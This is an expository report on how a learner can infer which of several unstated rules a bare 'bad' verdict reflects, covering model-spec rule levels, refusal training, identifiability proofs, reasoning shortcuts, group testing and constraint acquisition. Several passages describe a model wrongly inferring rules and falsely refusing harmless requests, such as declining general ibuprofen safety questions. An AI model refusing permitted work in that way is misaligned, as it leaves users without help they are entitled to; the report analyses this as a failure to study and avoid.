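# Inferring which of several rules was broken from a single disapproval signal

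## The problem: one "bad", several possible reasons

People who train or use AI systems often judge an output without giving a reason. A rater marks an answer as unacceptable, a user presses a thumbs-down button, or an automated grader returns a zero. If the output could have broken any of several unstated rules, the judgement doesn't show which one it broke. A system that learns from the judgement has to infer the reason or learn without it.

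Suppose a user with a sore back asks an assistant how much ibuprofen to take, and whether anyone on the same street has had this trouble. The assistant answers that 400 milligrams every six hours should do it, that Martin Hale at number 12 took that dose for his slipped disc, and that it worked bloody well. Hale (who is invented) is a private individual. The only feedback on the reply is the word "bad".

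The reply gives a drug dose, names a private person and swears. Any one of these, or any combination, could explain the verdict. All three are plausible objections because each conflicts with a provision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI gives every provision a level of authority that determines who may override it, and each of these three has a different level.

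| In the reply | Provision | Level | Who may override it | Still acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mg every six hours | Give information, but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give | Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction | General information, with a suggestion to seek qualified help |
| Martin Hale's slipped disc | Withhold private or sensitive information about people | Root | No developer or user | The office phone number of a public official |
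| The swearword | Avoid swearing | Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication | Swearing when a user asks for a realistic pirate |

Even when a company publishes its rules, the feedback may not include them. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who create training data. A labeler may consult the privacy provision while marking the Hale reply, but if only the mark enters the data, the model doesn't receive the provision. (OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.) A *latent rule* is one that governs which outputs meet with disapproval but that the learner never sees. The learner can only work with *candidate rules*, meaning rules it considers possible, whether or not they are in force. Besides the three in the table, "don't discuss ibuprofen" or "don't give house numbers" would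 explain the verdict just as well.

A *bare verdict* is a "good" or "bad" with no reason attached. Sometimes the original feedback included information about the reason that was later lost. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from its users' reactions after another step has turned each reaction into an approval score. One such reaction, "not my style", at least hints at the kind of fault the user had in mind, but the score records only the disapproval.

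### Predicting, attributing, identifying

A learner could have three goals here, which are easy to confuse. The simplest is to predict future disapproval. A more demanding goal is *attribution*, which means working out which rule a particular reply broke. The third is *rule identification*, which means recovering the list of rules in force, so that each can be applied, changed or dropped separately.

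A little notation helps to keep these apart. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, treat a user's requirements as an unknown set of K constraints, each of which some region of the possible outputs satisfies. An output meets the user's requirements if it lies in all K regions at once. Turn that round, and write B₁, B₂ and so on for the sets of outputs that break rule 1, rule 2 and so on. The *disapproved region* D is then the set of outputs that break at least one rule in force:

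D = B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ B_K

Prediction requires only telling whether an output is in D. Attribution means finding which of the B's contain an output already known to be in D. Rule identification means working out the B's themselves.

A learner can predict verdicts well without learning the rules behind them. Suppose the assistant has one chatty manner for medical questions, and in that manner it nearly always quotes a dose, tells a story about somebody and swears. A learner that tracks only the manner will predict the verdicts on this assistant's replies rather well, without representing doses, private people or swearing. But it can attribute the bad verdict on the Hale reply only to the manner, which nobody has a rule against.

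Better prediction does not entirely solve the problem. Suppose a learner predicts D exactly and returns "bad" for every reply that contains a dose, a private name or a swearword. It returns the same "bad" for the Hale reply as for a reply with only one of these faults. D is also the same set whether the trainers hold two separate rules, one against doses and one against private names, or a single broad rule against indiscreet medical talk that happens to cover exactly the same replies. No verdict on any reply distinguishes the two arrangements, but the difference matters as soon as somebody wants to drop the rule about doses and keep the one about names. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no preference data, more answers of the same kind never separate two hidden explanations that generate the same pattern of answers. The next section covers the formal limits.

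Attribution also differs from rule identification. If the user had added "you can't tell me about Mr Hale's back", the learner could attribute the verdict on this reply to privacy, but it still wouldn't know whether swearing is acceptable or how much the privacy rule covers. Conversely, a learner could know all the rules and still be unsure how they apply here, perhaps because it can't tell whether Hale is a private person or a local councillor who has talked about his back in public.

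Researchers who evaluate content moderation already score the first two goals separately. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports how well models decide whether any community rule was violated, and how often they recover the exact rule. It can score both because the benchmark has an answer key. Deployed systems usually don't have one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which concerns AI systems that comment on research papers, users had downvoted 283 of the comments. The researchers asked a language model to sort these by likely fault, then checked its work by reading 26 of them against the papers. Such a check can show that a comment was mistaken or trivial, but not why the user downvoted it, and the researchers acknowledge that they never observed the users' reasons.

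### When it matters which rule it was

A filter that blocks disapproved replies can work by predicting disapproval, without identifying which rule was broken, as long as the rules never change and the traffic resembles what it learned from. Few deployed systems operate under those conditions for long.

Developers repeal and rewrite rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision of the Model Spec removed outdated guidance for older models, and a September 2025 revision changed the style in which models should refuse. The rules on swearing have changed too. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* reported that, when the first draft came out, OpenAI was considering whether to let developers lift a prohibition on some profanity. In the 2025 version, a user can override the guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a pirate.

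Suppose the operator of the ibuprofen assistant drops the swearing rule. A learner that holds a list of rules can delete one entry, but a learner that holds only a predictor needs new verdicts. It can't safely reuse the old ones, because a reply with a swearword may have been judged "bad" for some other reason. The Hale reply should remain "bad" after the repeal, while a reply whose only fault was the language should become acceptable. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which rules led to each verdict, which the old data doesn't record. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process for making this kind of change, by modifying individual elements of the document as the company learns from deployment.

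The rules also differ in severity. A bare verdict labels both a swearword and the disclosure of a man's medical history "bad", so it doesn't help a learner choose between two imperfect replies. A rule's authority level determines who may override it, not how much harm a breach does. Still, authority and severity are roughly correlated, because OpenAI tries to reserve the root level for rules it considers necessary for all users, mostly prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic risk, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and the like.

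A learner that has merged the rules has even more trouble with exceptions, because each exception applies to only one rule. A request for pirate talk permits the swearing but not the dose. Giving out the mayor's office number is fine, but that doesn't loosen the rule about prescriptions. If the learner has only a general sense of which replies are bad, it can't link an exception to a particular rule, so it may ignore the exception or relax all the rules at once.

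OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs during training for unintended reasons and then misbehave when circumstances change. Suppose the learner settled on "don't discuss ibuprofen". It may make no visible mistakes on further questions about sore backs. But it declines when a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside another medicine, though general information would have been welcome, and it readily answers when a user asks about a neighbour's divorce. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) addresses this problem in the reward. The model commits to a plan before it answers, and a safe answer earns +2.0 if the plan is correct but −0.5 if the plan is well-formed but wrong.

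Finally, users ask why their requests were refused. OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can question the treatment. An assistant that only predicts disapproval can still produce a fluent explanation, but nothing ensures that the explanation names the rule the trainers had in mind. A user who changes the request to fit that explanation may be refused again.

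### How a verdict gets into training

What a learner takes from a bare verdict depends partly on how the verdict is used in training. The most direct method is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer continues training an existing model on examples of good output, making similar text more probable. Verdicts typically serve to filter those examples. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used this method as the first stage of training a dialogue agent called Sparrow. From the conversations in which people tried to provoke violations, they kept those that raters had scored as at least good and in which the agent broke no rule. This kind of filter would remove the Hale reply from the data, and the model would train on the remaining examples without any information about what was removed or why.

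A *reward model* is a separate model, trained on human or AI judgements, that scores outputs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a prototype safety checker for diabetes advice that applies five explicit rules, including no insulin when blood glucose is under 80 mg/dL and no insulin when glucose is falling fast. The proposed replacement is a learned reward model, whose training examples each consist of a patient's state, a recommendation and a safety verdict. Recommending insulin for a patient whose glucose is at 75 mg/dL and falling fast breaks both of these rules, but a verdict of "not approved" does not show which rules were broken.

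*Reinforcement learning* then uses the reward model's scores. The model being trained, called the policy, generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sparrow gets one reward at the end of each reply, so a low score applies to the whole reply, including its harmless words. Glaese and colleagues collected more detailed feedback than a single verdict, because they wrote 23 rules and asked raters about them one at a time (a later section covers the benefits of such feedback). But for reinforcement learning they averaged the rule scores and added the result to a score for general preference, so the policy received only one number for each reply.

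*Refusal training* uses any of these techniques to teach a model to decline harmful requests. The data are often pairs of responses to the same request, a refusal and an answer, with a label marking the preferred one. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that the label determines whether training reinforces the refusal or the answer, and that an AI judge that supplies the label doesn't store the intermediate decisions behind it, such as whether the request asked for actionable steps. Calling the judge again yields another verdict without revealing which decision produced it. If the label marks a refusal as better than the Hale reply, training might teach the model to protect neighbours or to turn away people with sore backs. Turning them away would be a *false refusal*, in which the model declines a harmless request, often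 because it resembles a harmful one.

A *constitution*, which some developers call a model spec, is a written document of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a new one in January 2026. Claude uses it to construct training data, including responses in line with the document's values and rankings of possible responses. Claude can see the principles when it does this, but a ranking by itself records only that one response was placed above another, not which passage decided the order. Anthropic has also moved from a list of standalone principles towards explanations of why it wants certain behaviour, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This complicates rule identification, because a document made largely of reasons doesn't divide neatly into B₁, B₂ and so on.

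In reinforcement learning, designers often score rule violations with a *cost function*, separate from the reward for doing the task. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost under a fixed limit. If the two were combined into a single score, enough reward could outweigh a violation. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, sets the limit at zero and uses about the barest signal possible, a bit that is 1 when an action was dangerous and 0 otherwise. The bit doesn't show what the danger was or how bad it was. *RT-Safe* (2026), a simulated city for testing agents, instead logs collisions, hazards such as oil and water, and traffic violations as distinct events, which a designer can treat as separate costs or add up. Gallego also tries a version with one bit for a whole episode, so the agent has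 to work out which step was at fault as well as what was wrong with it.

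## What a yes-or-no verdict can and cannot establish

Suppose a rater marks a reply "bad" exactly when it breaks at least one rule in force. The verdict is then a logical OR of separate violations. Number the candidate rules 1 to m. Let z_j be 1 if rule j is in force and 0 if it isn't, and let v_j(x) be 1 if reply x would break rule j. Then

bad(x) = (z₁ ∧ v₁(x)) ∨ (z₂ ∧ v₂(x)) ∨ … ∨ (z_m ∧ v_m(x)),

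where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The learner sees the verdicts and wants the z's. Assume for now that it can tell which candidate rules any reply would break, so that it knows the v's. A "good" then clears every candidate that the reply would have broken, because a single one in force would have made the verdict "bad". A "bad" establishes only that at least one of them is in force.

Real raters don't always follow a strict OR. One may overlook a single swearword but not three, or forgive a fault because the rest of the answer was useful. But the OR is roughly how people expect written prohibitions to work, and it is simple enough to calculate with.

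### One region, many rule lists

With verdicts on enough varied replies, a learner can in principle map the disapproved region as closely as it likes. The list of rules is another matter. Compare a list of two rules with a list of one:

| Reply | "No medical advice, no legal advice" | "No regulated professional advice" |
|---|---|---|
| A dose of ibuprofen | bad | bad |
| Wording for a contested will | bad | bad |
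| Both of these together | bad | bad |
| A recipe for soda bread | good | good |
| The load a loft beam can bear | good | bad (where engineering is a regulated profession) |

Verdicts on the first four replies fit both lists equally well, but a verdict on the reply about the loft beam separates them. An assistant that takes questions about anything will probably give a reply eventually whose verdict distinguishes the lists. If the assistant handles only medical and legal questions, though, the two lists forbid exactly the same replies, and no number of verdicts will tell them apart.

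A list can also contain a rule that no verdict reveals. For example, adding "no drug doses" to the two-rule list does not change which replies are disapproved, because every reply that quotes a dose already breaks the rule against medical advice. The extra rule makes a difference only if the trainers later lift the ban on medical advice, in which case it still forbids quoting doses.

The number of possible lists grows quickly. There are 52 ways to divide five kinds of forbidden reply into non-overlapping rules, and many more if the rules may overlap. Many *rule sets* can also score acceptably on the same data. A rule set is a classifier that calls a case positive if at least one of its rules applies, as in the OR model. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, took 30 candidate rules for each of four real datasets, scored every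 combination by its error rate plus a penalty of 0.1 per rule, and counted those under a chosen threshold. Between 15 and 2,807 rule sets qualified.

The top figure, from credit data, overstates the problem, because the threshold there was so loose that a set with no rules at all would have passed. None of these counts is a count of perfect fits. Still, the choice between similar performers had consequences. In one collection of rule sets for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, accuracy ranged only from 0.56 to 0.65, while two measures of how evenly the sets treated different groups varied a great deal. (Designers who infer cost functions for reinforcement learning face the same non-uniqueness.)

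### Six candidate rules, two in force

Even when the learner has a fixed list of candidate rules, each yes-or-no verdict provides limited information. Suppose there are six candidates, a to f, and the learner knows only that exactly two are in force. There are 15 possible pairs, all equally likely. Three verdicts can come out in only eight ways, which is too few to distinguish 15 pairs, so the learner needs at least four. Identifying the pair takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of information, and each verdict supplies at most one bit on average.

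Now the rater judges a reply that would break a, b and c.

If the verdict is "good", none of those three is in force, and the learner is left with only three of the 15 possible pairs (de, df and ef).

If the verdict is "bad", at least one of rules a, b and c is in force. That leaves 12 possible pairs: ab, ac and bc, plus the nine that combine one of a, b, c with one of d, e, f. Rule a belongs to five of the 12 (ab, ac, ad, ae and af), so the verdict raises the chance that it is in force from 5/15, or 33%, to 5/12, or about 42%. Rule a is therefore still probably not in force, even though the rater disapproved of a reply that breaks it. The chance for rule d, which the reply didn't break, drops from 33% to 25%.

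Approval is worth more here because it clears three candidates individually, whereas disapproval spreads suspicion over all three. In bits, the "good" is worth 2.3 and the "bad" 0.3. But this depends on how many candidates the reply breaks:

| Candidates the reply would break | Pairs left after "good" | Pairs left after "bad" | Average information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.92 |
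| 2 | 6 | 9 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 5 or 6 | cannot occur | 15 | 0 |

When a reply would break only one candidate rule, the advantage reverses. A "bad" then shows that the rule is in force and leaves five pairs, while a "good" leaves ten. In general, the less expected verdict rules out more possibilities. Disapproval is therefore also more informative than approval when most candidates are not in force. For example, with 100 candidates and two in force, there are 4,950 possible pairs. A reply that would break ten of the candidates leaves 4,005 pairs if it passes and 945 if it fails.

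*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) works through a driving rule with the same asymmetry. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may go only if the light is green and neither is present. The three yes-or-no facts (red light, green light, pedestrian) can combine in eight ways, only one of which gives "go". Someone told that the correct action was "go" can therefore infer all three facts, while someone told "stop" is left with seven possible combinations.

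The table also shows that four verdicts are not enough to guarantee an answer. After the first verdict the learner has three left, which can distinguish at most eight pairs, but every possible first reply could leave at least nine. The learner therefore needs five verdicts in the worst case, and five are enough only if somebody chooses the replies well, which the next section covers.

An answer with more possible values would raise the limit. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for a learner that may ask what a hidden item is. If each answer can take r values and N possibilities remain, the learner needs at least log_r N answers, rounded up. In their example, a system has to match four unlabelled detectors to the digits 0 to 3. It knows that the digits for two of the detectors add up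 to 3, as do the digits for the other two, which leaves eight possible matchings. Asking which digit a detector stands for identifies the correct matching in two questions, since each answer is one of four digits. With yes-or-no answers, it would take at least three.

### Rules that always occur together, and noisy verdicts

Suppose every reply that breaks rule e also breaks rule f, and vice versa, as when an assistant never quotes a dose without telling a story about a neighbour. The pairs ae and af then predict the same verdict on every reply, as do be and bf, ce and cf, and de and df. Of the 15 pairs, the learner can at best identify seven exactly, and for the other eight it can only narrow the answer down to two. More verdicts on such replies would not help. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025)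 point out that the difficulty can remain even when the concepts are labelled. If two concepts are strongly correlated in the training data, a model that recognises both perfectly can still use either one to predict the outcome, whichever one the true rule mentions. Telling which concept matters requires replies that contain one without the other.

Raters also make mistakes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that, in specific cases, researchers have proved that data from noisy processes tend to admit many models of nearly equal accuracy. The six-rule example shows one way this happens. Suppose the rater gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random. After a "good" on the reply that would break a, b and c, the learner can no longer rule out those three, because there is a 31% chance that at least one of them is in force. Such a reply deserves approval only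 one time in five, so mistaken approvals make up a large share of the approvals the learner sees. Errors weaken a "bad" much less, and it still raises the chance that at least one of the three is in force from 80% to 97%. On average, the verdict now carries 0.36 bits, half of what it did before.

Having several raters judge the same reply can average out random slips, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. If every rater mistakenly thinks Martin Hale is a public figure, they will all approve replies about his back, and their verdicts will fit a privacy rule that doesn't cover him just as well as they fit the rule the trainers intended.

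### Right verdicts from wrong concepts

So far we have assumed that the learner knows which candidate rules each reply would break. Usually it has to learn this too, including what counts as medical advice and who counts as a private person, and the same verdicts may be its only evidence.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in *neuro-symbolic* learning, which combines a neural network with explicit logic. The network takes an input, such as a photograph of a road, and predicts which concepts are present. Fixed logical rules then derive the final label from those concepts. Designers typically train the network on only the correct final labels, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. They have often assumed that the logic would force the network to learn the right concepts.

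*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training labels as well as any solution could, but with concepts that differ from the true ones. In the driving example, the network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car still stops when it should, so its behavior matches the labels. But if the same network is installed in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians because the network reports them as red lights. Similarly, a learner that has classed private names as swearing will treat them as permitted once the operator repeals the swearing rule.

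The proof rests on two conditions. The input must determine the true concepts, so that a perfect observer could read them off, and the concepts must determine the label. Both make the learner's task easier. Now take any relabelling that replaces each true combination of concepts with some combination leading to the same label. A network that reports the replacement every time gets every label right, so nothing in the labels counts against it. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count these relabellings for training data that contain every combination and no errors. If |S_y| is the number of combinations that lead to label y, the number of equally good solutions is

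∏_y |S_y|^|S_y|.

When three rules are joined by OR, one combination of violations (none) leads to "good" and the other seven lead to "bad". The network can map each of those seven to any of the seven and still predict every verdict perfectly, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 solutions, only one of which identifies the violations correctly. The count falls to one only when each label comes from a single combination, which never happens with an OR of two or more rules. Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce the count, because the formula already assumes complete and error-free data.

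These solutions are the ones available to a network that can learn any relabelling whatever. Restrictions and extra information reduce their number, by very different amounts:

- *Reconstruction.* The designers require the concepts to retain enough detail to rebuild the input, so that different combinations stay different. This leaves 7! = 5,040 solutions.
- *Concept labels.* Somebody states the true concepts for some examples, which fixes the reading of those combinations. Marconato and colleagues find that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations. With yes-or-no rules that number doubles with every rule added, and ten rules already have 1,024.
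- *Separate detectors*, or disentanglement. Each detector sees only its own aspect of the input. For an OR this removes every shortcut, provided the data include a faultless reply and, for each rule, a reply that breaks it alone. The faultless reply keeps all the detectors silent, and when a reply with only a swearword comes back "bad", only the swearing detector can account for it.

A learner may need far less labelling if it can generalise from one example of a concept to others. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) considers a system that must recognise two digits from their sum. When the sum is 10, nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 fit, and the label doesn't indicate which is correct. One labelled image of each digit resolves the ambiguity, because the system can compare new images with the labelled ones. The equivalent for a moderator would be one labelled violation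 per rule, though cases of "medical advice" vary more than images of a handwritten digit.

The remedies worked unevenly in practice. Marconato and colleagues first tested three neuro-symbolic systems on the parity of three bits, with every combination in the training data. They kept training until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All of these models had learned a shortcut, but none did when the systems had separate detectors. The harder second task was to add two handwritten digits after training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. All the systems learned shortcuts on this task even though they had separate detectors. The table gives the quality of the learned concepts as an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and runs here from 0 to 100. Scores below 95 usually indicated a shortcut.

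| Remedy added | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy (a push to use all concepts evenly) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The scores for the final sums stayed between 76 and 99.5, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had little idea which systems had learned to read digits.

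Training on two tasks at once worked better. On another set of digits, systems that learned only to add scored 0 on concepts, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Systems that learned both scored at least 98, because few wrong readings of the digits give both the right sum and the right product. The nearest equivalent for yes-or-no verdicts would be to judge the same replies under two different rule lists, such as those of a pharmacy and a children's game.

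On real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71 on actions and 39 on concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to about 60 and lowered the action score to 68.

All of these systems received the correct logic in advance. A learner that starts with bare verdicts may have to discover how the concepts combine as well as what they mean. Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts in a task where the system must say whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd. There are 64 when the logic is supplied and about 100,000 when the system has to learn the logic too. They also trained a model on every combination of odd and even digits except an even one followed by an odd one. It scored 0.99 on the combinations it had seen and 0.01 on the missing one. Full concept labels raised the score on the missing combination to 0.40, and concept labels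 together with examples of how true concepts map to answers raised it to 0.97.

Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview describes a more encouraging result for a single rule, a guarantee due to Wang and colleagues. It covers inputs that divide into k parts, with the same detector applied to each. An example is a reply with k sentences, which is bad if any sentence breaks the rule. The guarantee requires that a reply made entirely of clean sentences and one made entirely of violations get different verdicts, as they do here. A detector that predicts the verdicts well enough must then also classify the sentences well. The guarantee weakens quickly with length, because the bound on the sentence error is of the order of the k-th root of the verdict error. For a four-sentence reply, a verdict error of one in 10,000 guarantees only a sentence error of something like one in ten. With two rules,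 the guarantee fails. A reply full of swearing and one full of private names both get the verdict "bad", so the detector can't learn from the verdicts which kind of violation it has found.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. They have no fixed layer of logic, and their earlier training includes many uses of "medical advice" and "swearing", so they are unlikely to weight all 823,543 readings equally before they are trained on verdicts. But any such preference comes from that earlier training, not from the verdicts, and may not match what the raters meant.

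A learner with no such preference ought to stay undecided, but some common designs make that impossible. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes systems that give each concept its own independent probability. When the data can't separate several explanations, these systems commit to one without evidence. In the six-rule example, rules a, b and c each have a 5/12 chance of being in force after the "bad" verdict. A learner that stores these as independent probabilities puts the chance that none of the three is in force at (7/12)³, or about 20%, although the verdict has ruled that out. It can bring that figure to zero only by becoming certain of at least one rule. To represent "one of these, but I don't know which", it has to keep track of the 12 remaining pairs.

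## Separating the rules by choosing what gets judged

Verdicts are more informative when someone chooses which replies to judge. In the example with six candidate rules, exactly two of which are in force, the most informative first reply breaks two candidates, say a and b, because the chances of "good" (6 in 15) and "bad" (9 in 15) are then as close to equal as possible.

Suppose the verdict is "bad", which leaves nine pairs, each containing a, b or both. The learner next submits a reply that breaks a but not b. This is a *contrast case*, an output chosen to break one candidate rule but not another, so that the verdict separates them. A "good" verdict means b is in force, and two more verdicts identify its partner among c, d, e and f. A "bad" verdict means a is in force. Its partner could be any of the other five rules, so the learner submits a reply that breaks b and c, then one or two replies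 that each break a single candidate. This search takes at most five verdicts and four on average.

That is a small gain, because a learner that tried the candidate rules one at a time would also need at most five verdicts, and about 4.3 on average. Choosing combinations carefully helps more when there are many candidates and few are in force.

### Group testing

The US Army faced this problem in the 1940s, when it screened large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. The blood test was accurate, but the disease was rare, so nearly every test came back negative and gave little information. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several conscripts and testing the pool. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive result shows that at least one of them is infected. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the field that grew out of this idea. The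 field's basic model uses the same logical OR that turns rule violations into a verdict. A candidate rule corresponds to a conscript, a rule in force to an infected conscript, and a reply that breaks several candidate rules to a pool.

Suppose three of 60 candidate rules are in force. Dorfman's procedure would divide the candidates into, say, 15 groups of four and get a verdict on one reply per group. At most three groups would come back "bad", and the learner would then test each candidate in those groups separately, for a total of at most 27 verdicts.

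Repeated halving does better. The learner submits a reply that breaks 30 of the 60 candidates. If the verdict is "bad", at least one rule in force is among those 30. If it is "good", all three rules in force are among the other 30. Either way, the learner has 30 candidates that include a rule in force. It halves that set in the same way, to 15, then to at most 8, 4, 2 and 1, which finds one rule in six verdicts. The learner sets that rule aside and repeats the search with the remaining 59 candidates, then with 58, for 18 verdicts in all.

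No strategy could do much better. There are 34,220 possible lists of three from 60 candidates, but 15 verdicts can come out in only 32,768 ways, so at least 16 verdicts are necessary.

| Strategy, with three rules in force | Most verdicts needed, 60 candidates | Most verdicts needed, 120 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time | 59 | 119 |
| Dorfman's groups, retrying every member | 27 | 38 |
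| Repeated halving | 18 | 21 |
| Minimum for any strategy | 16 | 19 |

With K rules in force among H candidates, halving takes roughly K log₂ H verdicts, so when three rules are in force, doubling the number of candidates adds only three verdicts. A refinement first divides the candidates into K groups and then halves within each group. This reduces the number of verdicts to about K log₂(H/K), plus a term proportional to K, because it avoids early replies that break so many candidate rules that the verdict is almost always "bad".

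With halving, the learner needs each verdict before it can choose the next reply. A trainer who sends raters a single batch has to fix all the replies in advance, and certainty then takes more verdicts, with the number growing roughly as K² instead of K. If the trainer accepts a small chance of error, using replies that combine candidates at random reduces the number to the order of K log H, provided that few rules are in force.

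The advantage of group testing disappears when many of the candidates are in force. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that when the share in force is at least 36.9%, no strategy that must be certain of the answer can beat testing candidates one at a time. They also cite a conjecture that the same holds from one third upwards. In the six-candidate example, with two in force, the share is exactly one third. An operator checking which of a company's published rules its raters really enforce would probably find that most are in force, and could expect no help from group testing.

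A trainer who already knows the rules can teach them with far fewer verdicts. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) describes the best examples for teaching a concept that requires several conditions at once, such as "breaks none of the rules in force." The trainer first shows a reply that breaks every candidate rule except the three in force. A verdict of "good" rules out the other 57. Three more replies, each breaking a different one of the rules in force, complete the lesson in four verdicts. The minimum of 16 doesn't apply here because the trainer chooses the examples by already knowing the rules, and could also simply write them down.

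### Asking about part of an answer

Someone who organises exams may recognise a workable timetable without being able to write down all its requirements. *Constraint acquisition* methods let a program learn the requirements from such a person. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) dates these methods to the early 2000s and distinguishes passive methods, which learn from already labelled examples, from active methods, in which the program composes examples and asks about them.

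An active program starts with a list of candidate constraints. It proposes a solution that satisfies every constraint it has learned but breaks at least one candidate, and asks whether the solution is acceptable. After a "yes", it deletes every candidate that the solution breaks. After a "no", several candidates could be responsible, as with a "bad" verdict. Early programs asked only about complete solutions, and according to *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), the number of questions could grow exponentially. Later programs also ask *partial questions*, which show the user only part of the solution.

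*Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2020) works through an example that can be read as a timetable with eight exams and eight time slots. The user needs different slots for exams 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 3 and 4. The program starts with all 28 pairs of exams as candidates for needing different slots. It proposes a timetable with exams 1, 2 and 3 in the first slot and the rest spread out, and the user rejects it. At least one of the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 must therefore need different slots. The program then shows the user only the first four exams, and then only the first two, and the user rejects both. The user accepts exam 1 alone and exam 2 alone, so exams 1 and 2 must be in different slots.

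Three of those four questions were unnecessary. The answer for the first four exams had to be "no" because they still contained all three suspects, and a single exam can't clash with itself. Tsouros and Stergiou's revised procedure skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. This reduced the total by 35% to 80%, depending on the problem.

The same approach would partly work on the reply about Martin Hale. A rater could judge the sentence containing the dose on its own, then the sentence about Hale's back. But the timetable method relies on the convention that the user doesn't mark a partial timetable down for its missing exams. A rater may well mark a fragment of a reply "bad" because it no longer answers the question. And if the fault was an omission, such as failing to suggest a pharmacist, cutting the reply down will never isolate it.

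Even with partial questions, constraint acquisition can take thousands of questions. On Sudoku, the older procedure needed 11,529 and the revised one 5,960. Answering that many would exhaust a person, but an automated grader could do it. *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and Guns, 2023) reduced the number of questions by up to 72% by training a classifier during the process to predict which candidate constraints were real, based on those already settled. The predictions are used only to choose the next question, so a wrong one wastes questions but doesn't add a false constraint. The classifier did not help on a problem with randomly generated constraints, which had no pattern to learn.

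These programs stop when every list of requirements still consistent with the answers allows the same solutions. In this report's terms, they have then mapped the disapproved region, but they may not have identified the rules. Sudoku has 810 requirements that two particular cells must differ, and the procedure that asked 5,960 questions learned 648 of them, because the others follow from those. The 648 are enough for solving Sudoku. But if someone later removed one of them, a requirement that had depended on it could disappear too, even though nobody had chosen to remove it.

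### Checking whether the cases can settle the question

Before collecting any verdicts, a designer can check whether the planned cases could single out one explanation. Takemura and colleagues developed a check of this kind for neuro-symbolic systems, which can satisfy every constraint while using the wrong concepts, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. The designer supplies the constraints and the intended meaning of each detector. The algorithm confirms that the intended meanings satisfy the constraints, then searches for any other assignment of meanings that also does. If there is none, the constraints allow only the intended meanings. If there are alternatives, a repair procedure picks one, finds a detector whose meaning it gets wrong, adds that detector's intended meaning as a new constraint, and searches again.

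A simpler test that only checks whether two meanings can be swapped is not enough. Suppose three detectors stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one does not.

Verifying a proposed alternative is quick, but showing that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Counting the alternatives is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair from a given set of possible additions is NP-hard. On the benchmarks, searches took about half a second or less, even with 21 concepts, but they stopped at 10,000 alternatives, and four of the eight domains reached that cap. Repair succeeded in six domains, though in one of them, a set of driving scenes, this required stating the meaning of all 21 concepts.

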